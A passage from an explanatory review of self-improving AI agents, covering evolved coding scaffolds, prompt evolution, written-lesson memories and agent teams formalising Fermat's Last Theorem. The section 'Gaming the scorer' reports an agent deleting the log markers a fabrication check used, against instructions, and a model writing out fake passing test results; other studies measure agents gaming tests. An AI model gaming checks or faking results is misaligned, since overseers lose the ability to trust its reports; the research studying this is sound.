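This gives the system much more detailed feedback than FunSearch gets. The o1 model receives the failed solution, the hidden tests and their results, so Feldman's limits on learning from average scores don't apply. Showing a model the hidden tests also creates a risk that it will build the answers into the agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues checked the logs and code changes for this and found no sign of it.

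A child joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may contain something that helps a later version. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working children, the system picks it as a parent with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few children. For example, an archive might contain three agents:

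| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 0.047 | 0.5 | 6.0% |
| B | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 25.5% |
| C | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 68.5% |

B has the highest score, but C is the most likely parent because the system hasn't tried to improve it yet. Even A has a small chance of being chosen.

### What the archive and self-modification add

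The team ran 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages. The team also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
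| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Earlier results affect later attempts. Without an archive, one bad edit handicapped every later version, and the system made almost no progress. Always editing the best agent worked better but scored about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and a system that edits only the current best would have abandoned them.

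Self-modification accounted for only a little over a third of the system's gain on SWE-bench. The score rose by 30 points when improved agents did the editing, and by 19 points when the starting agent made every edit.

The paper does not directly compare the method with independent attempts, which here would mean 80 separate edits of the starting agent. The full run on SWE-bench also cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. More money might not have helped the run without self-modification, which used a fixed editor, because its progress soon slowed.

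The agents also changed how much work they did on each task. Early improvements let them view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of the whole file. Later improvements had them try a task several times and ask a model to choose the best solution. This is repeated sampling inside the agent, and no baseline gives the starting agent the same number of tries.

Luck also inflates some of the scores. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, where the starting agent solved 14.2%. Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem with noisy scores in the mathematics exam.

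*MemCodex* (Wang and Liu, 2026) applies the archive method to the code that organises an agent's memory, and uses a statistical test to guard against lucky results. If a child is more accurate than its parent but no cheaper to run, it joins the archive only if luck is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The test considers only the questions that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. If the child wins eight of these and loses two, luck alone would produce a result at least this good 5.5% of the time, and the system rejects the child. If it wins nine and loses one, the figure is 1.1%, and the system accepts it. However, a strict test also rejects many small but real improvements.

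### Using the evolved agents elsewhere

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested the finished agents with other models and on the benchmark they had not evolved on.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
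| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved there. The Polyglot agent had evolved with o3-mini, and its advantage nearly disappeared with the two Claude models, so many of its changes may have made up for weaknesses particular to o3-mini. An agent that evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

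These are gains in programming. It is a further question whether the agents got better at making improvements, and whether that skill transfers too.

### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself, because rewriting its own code is a programming task. The same wouldn't hold for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems doesn't make it a better programmer. The step in which o1 proposes improvements is fixed, so agents can't change how the system diagnoses failures.

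*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part solves tasks and the other edits the whole program, including itself. The editing part starts with only a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

On Polyglot, this system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The team also gave it two tasks unlike ordinary programming. In the first, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the second, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, then were tested on writing rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on test tasks over five runs.

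| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editor | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review make the improvement look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and a later agent that accepted nearly every paper got 49% right. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version is not statistically significant, but they didn't need to be adapted by hand.

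The editing part also built tools for its own work without being told to. It wrote code to track scores across versions and began keeping notes, so the system was improving its own record as well as adding to it. In one run, it noted that version 55 was too harsh on papers, version 64 was better balanced and version 66 accepted almost everything, then planned how to correct the mistake.

### Do better ways of improving carry over?

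Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the editing skill was general by moving hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the editing part and gave it 50 cycles to produce a good grader. The evolved editor reached a median score of 0.630, while the original editor and one from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine both had a median of 0.

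The team then transferred each half of the hyperagent separately. The evolved editor improved the score by 0.620 when paired with the original task-solving part, while the evolved task-solving part improved it by only 0.100 when paired with the original editor. So nearly all the benefit came from a better way of making improvements. This is the best evidence so far that such a skill can transfer while the weights stay frozen.

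The result is less impressive over a longer run. After 200 cycles with self-modification switched on, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610 and those with earlier experience reached 0.640, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Experience elsewhere gave the system a head start but may not have raised the level it could eventually reach.

*SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) applies the archive method to prompts and leaves the rest of the agent's code unchanged. A prompt agent reads another agent's results and rewrites that agent's instructions. It first practises on a mixture of tasks while evolving its own instructions. The team then freezes those instructions and has the prompt agent write prompts for a target task. Across five tasks, the resulting prompts averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a hand-written prompt. The average fell to 74.9% without the practice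 stage and to 72.6% without the archive.

Agents that practised only on unrelated tasks still beat the hand-written prompt, and Tao and colleagues conclude from this that the skill generalises. But an agent with no practice usually beats the prompt too, so it is fairer to compare the practised agents with an unpractised one. The third row of this table comes from subtracting the gaps they report from their main results.

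| Practice before the target task | Mathematics (AIME) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt, no prompt agent | 57.6% | 37.3% | 76.5% |
| None | 62.8% | 39.8% | 76.2% |
| Unrelated tasks | 62.9% | 38.4% | 76.5% |
| Mixture with related tasks | 64.2% | 43.4% | 78.2% |

Practice on unrelated tasks barely helped. The same was true for Sudoku, which was never in the practice mixture, where the result was 99.90% after practice and 99.95% without it. In this system, learning to write better prompts helped mainly on tasks similar to the practice tasks. Hyperagents may have transferred better because they could build tools that are useful for any task, such as the score tracker.

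### Inherited machinery, fixed surroundings

These systems are closer to biological evolution than AlphaEvolve is, because each new agent inherits the tools and procedures it will use to edit its own children. In both cases, a frozen model produces every variant. Watson and Szathmáry argued that past selection can shape later variation in this way. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, where evolved agents make the edits, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. A biological lineage might similarly evolve a way of developing in which fewer mutations are fatal.

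Gains accumulate through this inheritance. After one agent gained the tool for replacing a single passage in a file, many successful descendants built on it. The best mathematics grader in one hyperagent run was only five edits from its starting point, but those edits drew on notes and tools from many earlier versions. Progress still levelled off within a few hundred cycles, possibly because the tasks stayed the same.

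The archive has no real counterpart in nature, because even the earliest agents can still become parents at the end of a run. As in nature, though, selection is short-sighted, since a high score doesn't guarantee good descendants. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which tries to correct this by judging an agent partly on how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead changes the editing step. It compares results across agents and tasks to find out which features help, whereas most earlier systems plan each edit from a single failure of a single agent.

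Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let the agents change the model, the tasks, the scorer, the number of cycles or, in their main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. They also tried letting hyperagents rewrite that rule, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents came up with a version of a standard method that balances high scores against untried options. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the hand-written rule, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

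### Gaming the scorer

A self-modifying agent can also raise its score by interfering with the test. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a case of this when they used their system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result, such as a set of passing tests, without running anything. The team scored agents on how well they prevented this. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever it really used a tool, and if the model imitated those markers in its own text, the check counted it as a fabrication.

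One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with real improvements, such as removing imaginary results from the text. Another got a perfect score after only two edits because it had removed the markers the check relied on, against instructions. The fault remained, but the check could no longer detect it.

The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, because this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible. But the check still depended on a log that the agent's own code produced, so an agent can game a scorer even if it can't edit the scorer's code. Exploiting a loophole also does more damage here than in a search for circle packings, where it spoils one answer. Here the exploit becomes part of a high-scoring agent, which is likely to be chosen as a parent for new agents.

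Gaming is common even when agents don't edit themselves. An early study in *SpecBench* (2026) had agents repeatedly try to improve programs using public tests. The public score rose with no gain on held-out tests in 73.8% of attempts on one benchmark and 46.8% on another.

Self-modification doesn't necessarily make agents more likely to game tests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured gaming on 38 programming cases not used for selection. The starting agent gamed the test in 55% of them, and two of its descendants did so in 39% and 32%. This is encouraging, but the larger drop is only about nine cases, and the paper doesn't identify which edits caused the change.

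### Do scaffolds only draw out existing ability?

A sceptic could accept all these gains and still argue that the model had the ability from the start. An agent that has to overwrite a whole file to change one line is limited by its tool, and a better tool lets it use the ability it already has. Scott's man with the new razor blade also shaves better without having learned anything.

Some of the evidence supports this. The Polyglot agent barely helped stronger models, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better models need simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks. Hyperagents gained many of their early points just by answering in the right format. *SEAR* (2026) cites work that attributes a substantial share of apparent self-improvement in agents to chance.

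The model also limits what a scaffold can achieve. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their own scaffolds for playing games, all using the same frozen model. They improved on moderately difficult games, and on the easier puzzles the gains carried over to unseen levels. But they made no meaningful progress on NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, because the model was too weak and the feedback contained too little information.

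*CyberEvolver* (2026) provides evidence against the objection by comparing evolved scaffolds with repeated sampling on computer security tasks. The evolved scaffolds solved more tasks than the original scaffold did with 16 tries at each task, so they did more than raise the chance of a lucky success. However, the scaffolds evolved separately for each target, so this result is not evidence of transfer. The SWE-bench results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also count against the objection. This model was newer than the one used in the evolution run, but it solved only 19.0% of the tasks with the starting scaffold, compared with 59.5% with the evolved one. Even if the model already had the ability to solve these tasks, it couldn't use most of that ability without changes that the system had found through experience.

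In one sense, the objection is always true. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the Darwin Gödel Machine's code and archive as changeable, and its model and feedback as fixed resources. A single unchanging program with access to the same resources could simulate the whole process, so self-editing doesn't make anything computable that wasn't before. Finding the key doesn't do that for Doyle's codebreaker either, but the codebreaker still learns something by finding it. The evolved scaffold took two weeks and $22,000 to find, and the next agent can start with it.

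These agents also differ from the razor in that they made their own tools after failing without them, whereas the razor's owner bought the new blade. The agents therefore meet the requirement that an improvement come from the system's own experience. Better models may make some of those tools unnecessary, but a frozen model will still need an external memory.

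## Written lessons carried from one task to the next

On a simulated shopping site, a user asks an AI agent for the date of their first purchase. The agent finds a table headed "Recent Orders" and reports the latest date in it, which is wrong. A second agent uses the same frozen model but has notes from earlier tasks in its prompt. Guided by these notes, it goes to the full order history and finds the right date.

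In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes notes on finished tasks and reads them during later ones. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes its agents' code, this system changes only the text that the model reads. It tests transfer more directly than the earlier cases because the agent uses notes from one task on another.

### One lesson from attempt to reuse

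In another of Ouyang and colleagues' examples, the agent searched a shop with a vague query, got a long list full of irrelevant products and failed the task. The same model that runs the agent then judged the attempt. It saw the task, the agent's actions and the final page, but not the correct answer.

After a failure, the system prompts the model to explain what went wrong and write up to three lessons that don't mention particular websites. Here the lessons were to make search queries more precise and to use the site's filters. After a success, the model writes down why the approach worked. Each note has a title, a one-sentence summary and a few sentences of advice, and the system stores it with the task and the full log of the attempt.

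The system converts the wording of each new task into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then finds the earlier task with the closest embedding and adds that task's notes to the agent's instructions. Before each action, the agent has to discuss whether to use each note. In this example, the lessons helped the agent avoid repeating a mistake. In a search for well-reviewed men's shoes, a note about category filters cut the agent's work from 29 steps to 10.

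These examples were picked to show the benefit, but the notes also helped on average. On WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on simulated websites, they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9%. The agent attempted the tasks one after another, so the notes came from earlier tasks, though often on the same site. On the shopping tasks, adding notes on failures to notes on successes raised the success rate from 46.5% to 49.7%.

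Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a system called ACE that keeps its lessons in one long document, the playbook. (They are not the Zhang and Hu who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine.) ACE gives a single model three roles. The generator attempts a task and notes which playbook entries helped or misled it. The reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the curator turns them into short new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook, removes near-duplicates and updates each old entry's counts of how often it helped and how often it did harm.

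They tested ACE on AppWorld, where Lin and colleagues' evolver had found the missing access token. ACE wrote its playbook on one set of tasks and then used it on others. The average score of the frozen model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% when the reflector wasn't given the correct answers, because it could learn enough from error messages and the results of running code.

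### Notes compared with extra attempts

An agent without notes could spend the same effort retrying each task. Ouyang and colleagues' results on the 187 shopping tasks allow a comparison of the two approaches.

| | One attempt | Five attempts, model picks one | Five attempts, at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 39.0% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| With notes | 49.7% | 55.1% | 62.1% |

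One attempt with notes beat five attempts without them when the model had to choose the best of the five itself. The five attempts would have done slightly better if a perfect judge had chosen among them, but they used about five times as many tokens, whereas the notes added only about 4% across WebArena. When the model makes five attempts with notes, it also compares the attempts to write better lessons.

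Xu, Sordoni and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library*, made the comparison with equal resources. Their Microsoft Research system, EvoLib, stores reusable skills, such as a function from a working program, and insights about common mistakes. It has no access to correct answers. For programming problems, for example, the model writes its own tests and scores its solutions by how many they pass.

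EvoLib merges similar entries and gives each one a weight that affects how often the model sees it. The main part of the weight compares attempts on the same problem that had entry $z$ in the prompt with attempts that did not:

$$G(z) = \log(\text{average score with } z) - \log(\text{average score without } z)$$

If attempts score 0.6 on average with an entry and 0.4 without it, the gain is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. EvoLib averages this gain over all the problems on which it has tried the entry, so a single misjudged attempt has little effect. Skills also get credit for appearing in a good solution in the first place. Useful entries therefore become more common in prompts, much as fitter types become more common in a population.

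| Test | One attempt | Best of many independent attempts | EvoLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 57.0% | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| Programming (BigCodeBench Hard) | 29.7% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench Hard) | 58.8% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

The last two columns show results for the same budget. Most of the improvement over a single attempt came from extra attempts, and the library added about three points. On LiveCodeBench, a method that repeatedly combines and refines solutions to one problem, with no memory of other problems, also reached 70.0%.

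In these tests, EvoLib worked through the same set of problems several times, so some of its gain could have come from practice on each problem. To check this, Xu and colleagues gave every problem its own library. EvoLib did worse this way than with a shared library, especially at larger budgets, so some of the lessons must have helped with other problems.

Xu and colleagues also tested EvoLib on several types of planning puzzles, with only one attempt at each puzzle. Its success rate was 72.8%, compared with 62.8% for the plain model and 65.0% for Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model keeps rewriting one set of notes. An easy-to-hard order might have helped by acting as a curriculum, so they ran the puzzles from easy to hard, from hard to easy and in random order. EvoLib beat Dynamic Cheatsheet each time, and its lead was largest, at nine points, in random order. That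 is encouraging because real users don't sort their requests by difficulty, but it is only one benchmark.

Notes can also help with a task the agent has already tried. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent with a memory of feedback attempted the same 97 difficult tasks four times. In the better of two versions, it solved 9 tasks in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23. Without the memory, the agent solved only 13 different tasks across all four rounds. This is learning in Simon's sense of doing the same task better the next time, but it isn't transfer to new tasks.

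### Prompts that evolve

Systems usually keep notes alongside an agent's instructions, but they can also rewrite the instructions themselves. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this by evolution. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and tries it on a few training examples. A model then reads the log of each attempt, the score and any comments from the scorer, such as compiler errors, and writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same examples, GEPA adds it to a pool of prompts and tests it on a larger validation set.

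One task was to answer questions that need two searches. The prompt for the second search started as a single line naming the input and output. GEPA turned it into a page of advice, including a warning not to just rephrase the original question. For example, if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the evolved prompt has the model search for the region.

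GEPA finds the best prompt for each validation example and chooses the next prompt to revise from among these winners. If it always revised the prompt with the highest average score, the search could get stuck on one approach. A made-up case with three prompts and four examples shows how the selection works.

| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
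|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.650 | 75% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 25% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0% |

Prompt A wins three examples and B wins one, so GEPA picks A for revision three times as often as B. C has the best average but wins nothing, so GEPA doesn't revise it. B has the worst average, but it may contain the advice that A lacks for the fourth example. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average, which could still be C. On four benchmarks, choosing which prompts to revise this way raised scores by 12.4 points, while always revising the prompt with the best average raised them by 6.1.

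Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model attempt each problem several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Both methods started with the small model Qwen3-8B, and GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
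| Two-step questions (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Protecting private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

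GEPA's gain was more than twice as large as GRPO's, with about a sixth of the attempts. It used most of those attempts to choose between prompts and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompt. GRPO did clearly better on AIME, where a model may need better mathematical skill rather than clearer instructions.

However, GRPO received only a score for each attempt, while GEPA also received text describing what had gone wrong. This gave GEPA the advantage that a programmer with error messages has over natural selection. The comparison shows that a frozen model can use such feedback very efficiently, but not that changing text is always better than changing weights.

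In *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie evolved prompts while training the model's weights with reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems harder than those used in training, the combination solved 45.1%, compared with 38.8% for reinforcement learning alone and 40.0% for prompt evolution alone.

### Ideas passed between evolutionary runs

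By default, AlphaEvolve and similar systems start each run without the lessons of earlier ones. *EvoMem* adds a memory to such a system. After a run, a model reviews the changes that made programs better and describes about 100 ideas. The system keeps around 13 of them, favouring ideas that improved on the parent program and rarely led to worse descendants. In later runs, it shows the model up to three relevant ideas before each change to a program.

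The tests excluded any memory from the benchmark under test, so every gain came from other problems, though some of these were closely related to it. For example, a method from a problem about triangles, which spreads points apart by simulated repulsion, helped to pack circles. Averaged over nine benchmarks, final scores rose by 6.4% with memory, and runs with memory matched the best scores of runs without it 5.9 times as fast.

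The second figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because it averages ratios. If memory makes one run three times as fast and another three times as slow, the ratios 3 and 1/3 average 1.67, although memory has made no difference overall. Results also varied widely, and in the worst case a run with memory needed 20 times as many candidates as the run without it.

New programs used only 4.05% of the ideas shown to the model, as measured by an automated check. That was still 16 times the rate for randomly chosen ideas, so the retrieval step was finding relevant ones. A few good ideas may be enough, because every later program in an evolutionary run can inherit them.

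*SEDIMA* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) reports smaller gains from a similar memory that groups related insights. The memory raised average scores by 5.5% on one programming benchmark and 6.6% on another, within a budget of 100 candidates. With OpenEvolve, runs using the memory matched the best results of runs without it in 32.3% fewer iterations.

### A comparison on changing tasks

Most of these tests draw every task from a single benchmark. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, tested what happens when the tasks or facts change, and its results are the strongest evidence against relying on written lessons. Of the eight methods it compared on Qwen3-8B, two (GEPA and ACE) changed only text, four trained the weights, and two compressed earlier material into small added components or temporary weight changes.

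Each method learned from a series of stages in a fixed order and carried its prompt, playbook or weights from one stage to the next. After every stage, the researchers tested it on all of them. Suppose that the original model has accuracy $B_k$ on stage $k$, and that the method has raised or lowered this to $A_k$ just before it starts to learn from that stage. With $K$ stages, its forward transfer is

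$$\frac{(A_2-B_2)+(A_3-B_3)+\dots+(A_K-B_K)}{K-1}$$

This is the average amount by which earlier stages have already improved a method's results on a new stage. A method that only memorises earlier stages will score about zero, and one that learns misleading lessons will score below zero.

The first series of tasks covered software tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. ACE followed the same pattern to a lesser degree. Only self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three subjects. This method trains the weights on new material while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version.

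GEPA's loss resembles catastrophic forgetting but is easier to fix. The experiment carried a single prompt from one subject to the next, though each subject required its own answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format earned no marks. Rewriting the prompt for biology may therefore have led the system to put its financial answers in the wrong format. A system that saved the old prompt under "finance" could load it again, as ReasoningBank does with its notes. The result is a good argument against storing every lesson in one text that the system keeps rewriting.

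That remedy wouldn't help with the second series, in which the methods used companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 to predict whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting future years as they learned from past ones. GEPA had added general advice about financial analysis that didn't help with later reports. GRPO also got worse, while self-distillation reached about 62% on future years.

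Share prices are hard to predict, though, and the untrained model was right only about half the time. Each year had 50 test reports. If the 62% comes from a single year, the model got 31 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that written lessons can overfit than that self-distillation can predict the market.

The third series used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA learned the changed facts best, by writing them into the prompt, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. The appendix reports a version of the test that excludes changes that only affected formatting. In that version, the four methods that trained the weights caused little or no drop in scores on unchanged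 facts. Two of them, including self-distillation, didn't learn the new facts, while the other two, including GRPO, learned some.

Written lessons did better in the last test, where agents carried out chains of linked tasks in a simulated Gmail. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger Qwen model (32 billion weights) from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains, and it helped at every chain length. But no separate chains were set aside for testing, so the gain doesn't establish that the lessons transfer to new chains. Training on a stronger agent's successful runs also raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains, from zero to 40.0%.

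The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. This is reasonable for a small model used without its reasoning mode, and they acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. A stronger model might write better lessons and judge better when they apply. No weight-based method was best in every setting either.

### How written records decay

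Some notes are wrong from the start because the system misjudged the attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on labelling terms in financial documents. Without the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% as it worked through the test, but with them it rose to 76.7%. A moderate rate of misjudgment does less damage. ReasoningBank's judge was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% gave similar results.

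Good notes can also interfere with each other. ReasoningBank's success rate on the shopping tasks was 49.7% with notes from one earlier task, but it fell to 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Records of whole attempts can be worse than no records. When Xu and colleagues gave the model full logs of past attempts on the planning puzzles, its success rate fell from 62.8% to 39.4%. Microsoft's article about its *EvoLib* system says that a growing archive of experience isn't learning unless the system can find what is useful in it.

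Even harmless-looking text can make a model much less accurate. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make a model fail at mathematics. The prompt it found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model usually worked on the problem but copied the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of filling in its answer. GEPA had searched for harmful text, so an ordinary record is unlikely to contain anything as harmful, but the result shows how sensitive a model can be to irrelevant text.

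Retrieval can fail by choosing the wrong note or never choosing the right one. Tasks with similar wording may need different methods, and a useful idea may come from a task that sounds unrelated. On a 12-dimensional kissing number problem, *EvoMem* retrieved only 3.3% of its stored ideas during the whole experiment. Some of the rest were surely irrelevant, but the system could not learn which ones were useful without trying them.

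A growing record eventually has to be shortened to fit in the context window, and shortening can destroy it. Zhang and colleagues observed this failure, which they call context collapse, when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. It had built up 18,282 tokens of notes and reached 66.7% accuracy. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. Repeated rewriting can also do slower damage by removing the conditions attached to advice. For example, "Sort by date if the oldest orders come last" might become "sort by date", which is wrong on other pages.

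ACE adds and updates separate entries instead of rewriting the whole playbook. The resulting playbook is long, but in one test 91.8% of the input came from a cache of text the model had already processed, which cut the cost of input by 82.6%. Separate entries also let a person read the playbook and delete anything false, outdated or private, which is hard to do with a single fact in a model's weights.

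### Lessons that build on earlier lessons

The evidence for accumulation is weaker than the evidence for transfer. Ouyang and colleagues trace a series of ReasoningBank notes about finding a user's information on a website. The first gave simple instructions, such as looking for navigation links. Later notes added checking that the agent had the right item, then using search and filters to avoid missing anything, and finally comparing the results with the task's requirements. This looks like accumulation, since the agent reads old notes during the attempts that produce new ones. But the researchers chose this single example, and the system never checks whether a new note depends on an old one.

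EvoLib gives better evidence because it deliberately merges old and new entries. When Xu and colleagues turned off merging, results got worse, particularly at larger budgets. Each entry also has a weight, part of which credits the entry for helping with later attempts, and new entries come from those attempts. Without that part of the weight, results got much worse. But these tests used at most a few hundred problems, so they can't show whether a library would keep improving over thousands.

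Written lessons can also help a model other than the one that produced them. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had evolved with Qwen3-8B and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company. Its average score rose from 53.0% to 62.0%, compared with 65.2% when it used prompts evolved for it. Any agent that can read a lesson can try to use it, whereas weights trained for one model normally can't be moved to a different one.

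## Teams of agents building on a shared body of results

Agents that can read each other's lessons can pool what they learn. A team of them can work for weeks and produce far more text than fits in one model's context window. Computer-checked mathematics is a good test of whether many copies of a model can build up knowledge this way, because a program checks every result before the team relies on it.

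Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which ran to 129 pages, in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of the whole theorem in 11 days in August 2026. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as much as Mathlib, the community library of checked mathematics that they built on. A human-led project at Imperial College London, which takes a more modern route to the theorem, has funding until 2029.

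### The proof checker as scorer

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Its error messages show where a proof fails, but it rejects a half-finished proof of a hard theorem just as it rejects nonsense. To get credit for partial progress, the agents have to break the theorem into pieces that Lean can check separately.

They did this on Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues describe in *Prove2Me* (2026). The platform stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof. An agent posts a statement ending in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and any agent can then submit a proof or a disproof. A proof may rely on other statements that nobody has proved yet, and Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch.

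One of their examples is a theorem about cubes in $n$ dimensions. If you pick more than half of a cube's corners, at least one of them must have $\sqrt{n}$ or more picked neighbours. The proof-sketch derives this theorem, $T$, from three main lemmas and a small helper, so Lean checks only that

$$(L_1 \wedge L_2 \wedge L_3 \wedge L_4) \Rightarrow T$$

An agent can then work on each lemma as a separate task, without loading the rest of the project. When agents have proved all four, the platform marks $T$ as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after publication, so a proof that relies on it stays valid.

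This graph of statements and proofs is the system's record. Agents use it to find open statements to work on, and they can search plain-language descriptions of proved statements for results to reuse. Earlier results therefore directly affect later attempts.

Keeping each success saves attempts here too, as it did in the search for better programs. The final proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems. An agent with a 99.9% chance of proving each one would prove them all in a single pass about once in 7 trillion attempts. If it keeps the proofs that Lean accepts and retries only the failures, it needs about 30 extra tries. This assumes somebody has already found the right 29,511 statements, which is a large part of the work.

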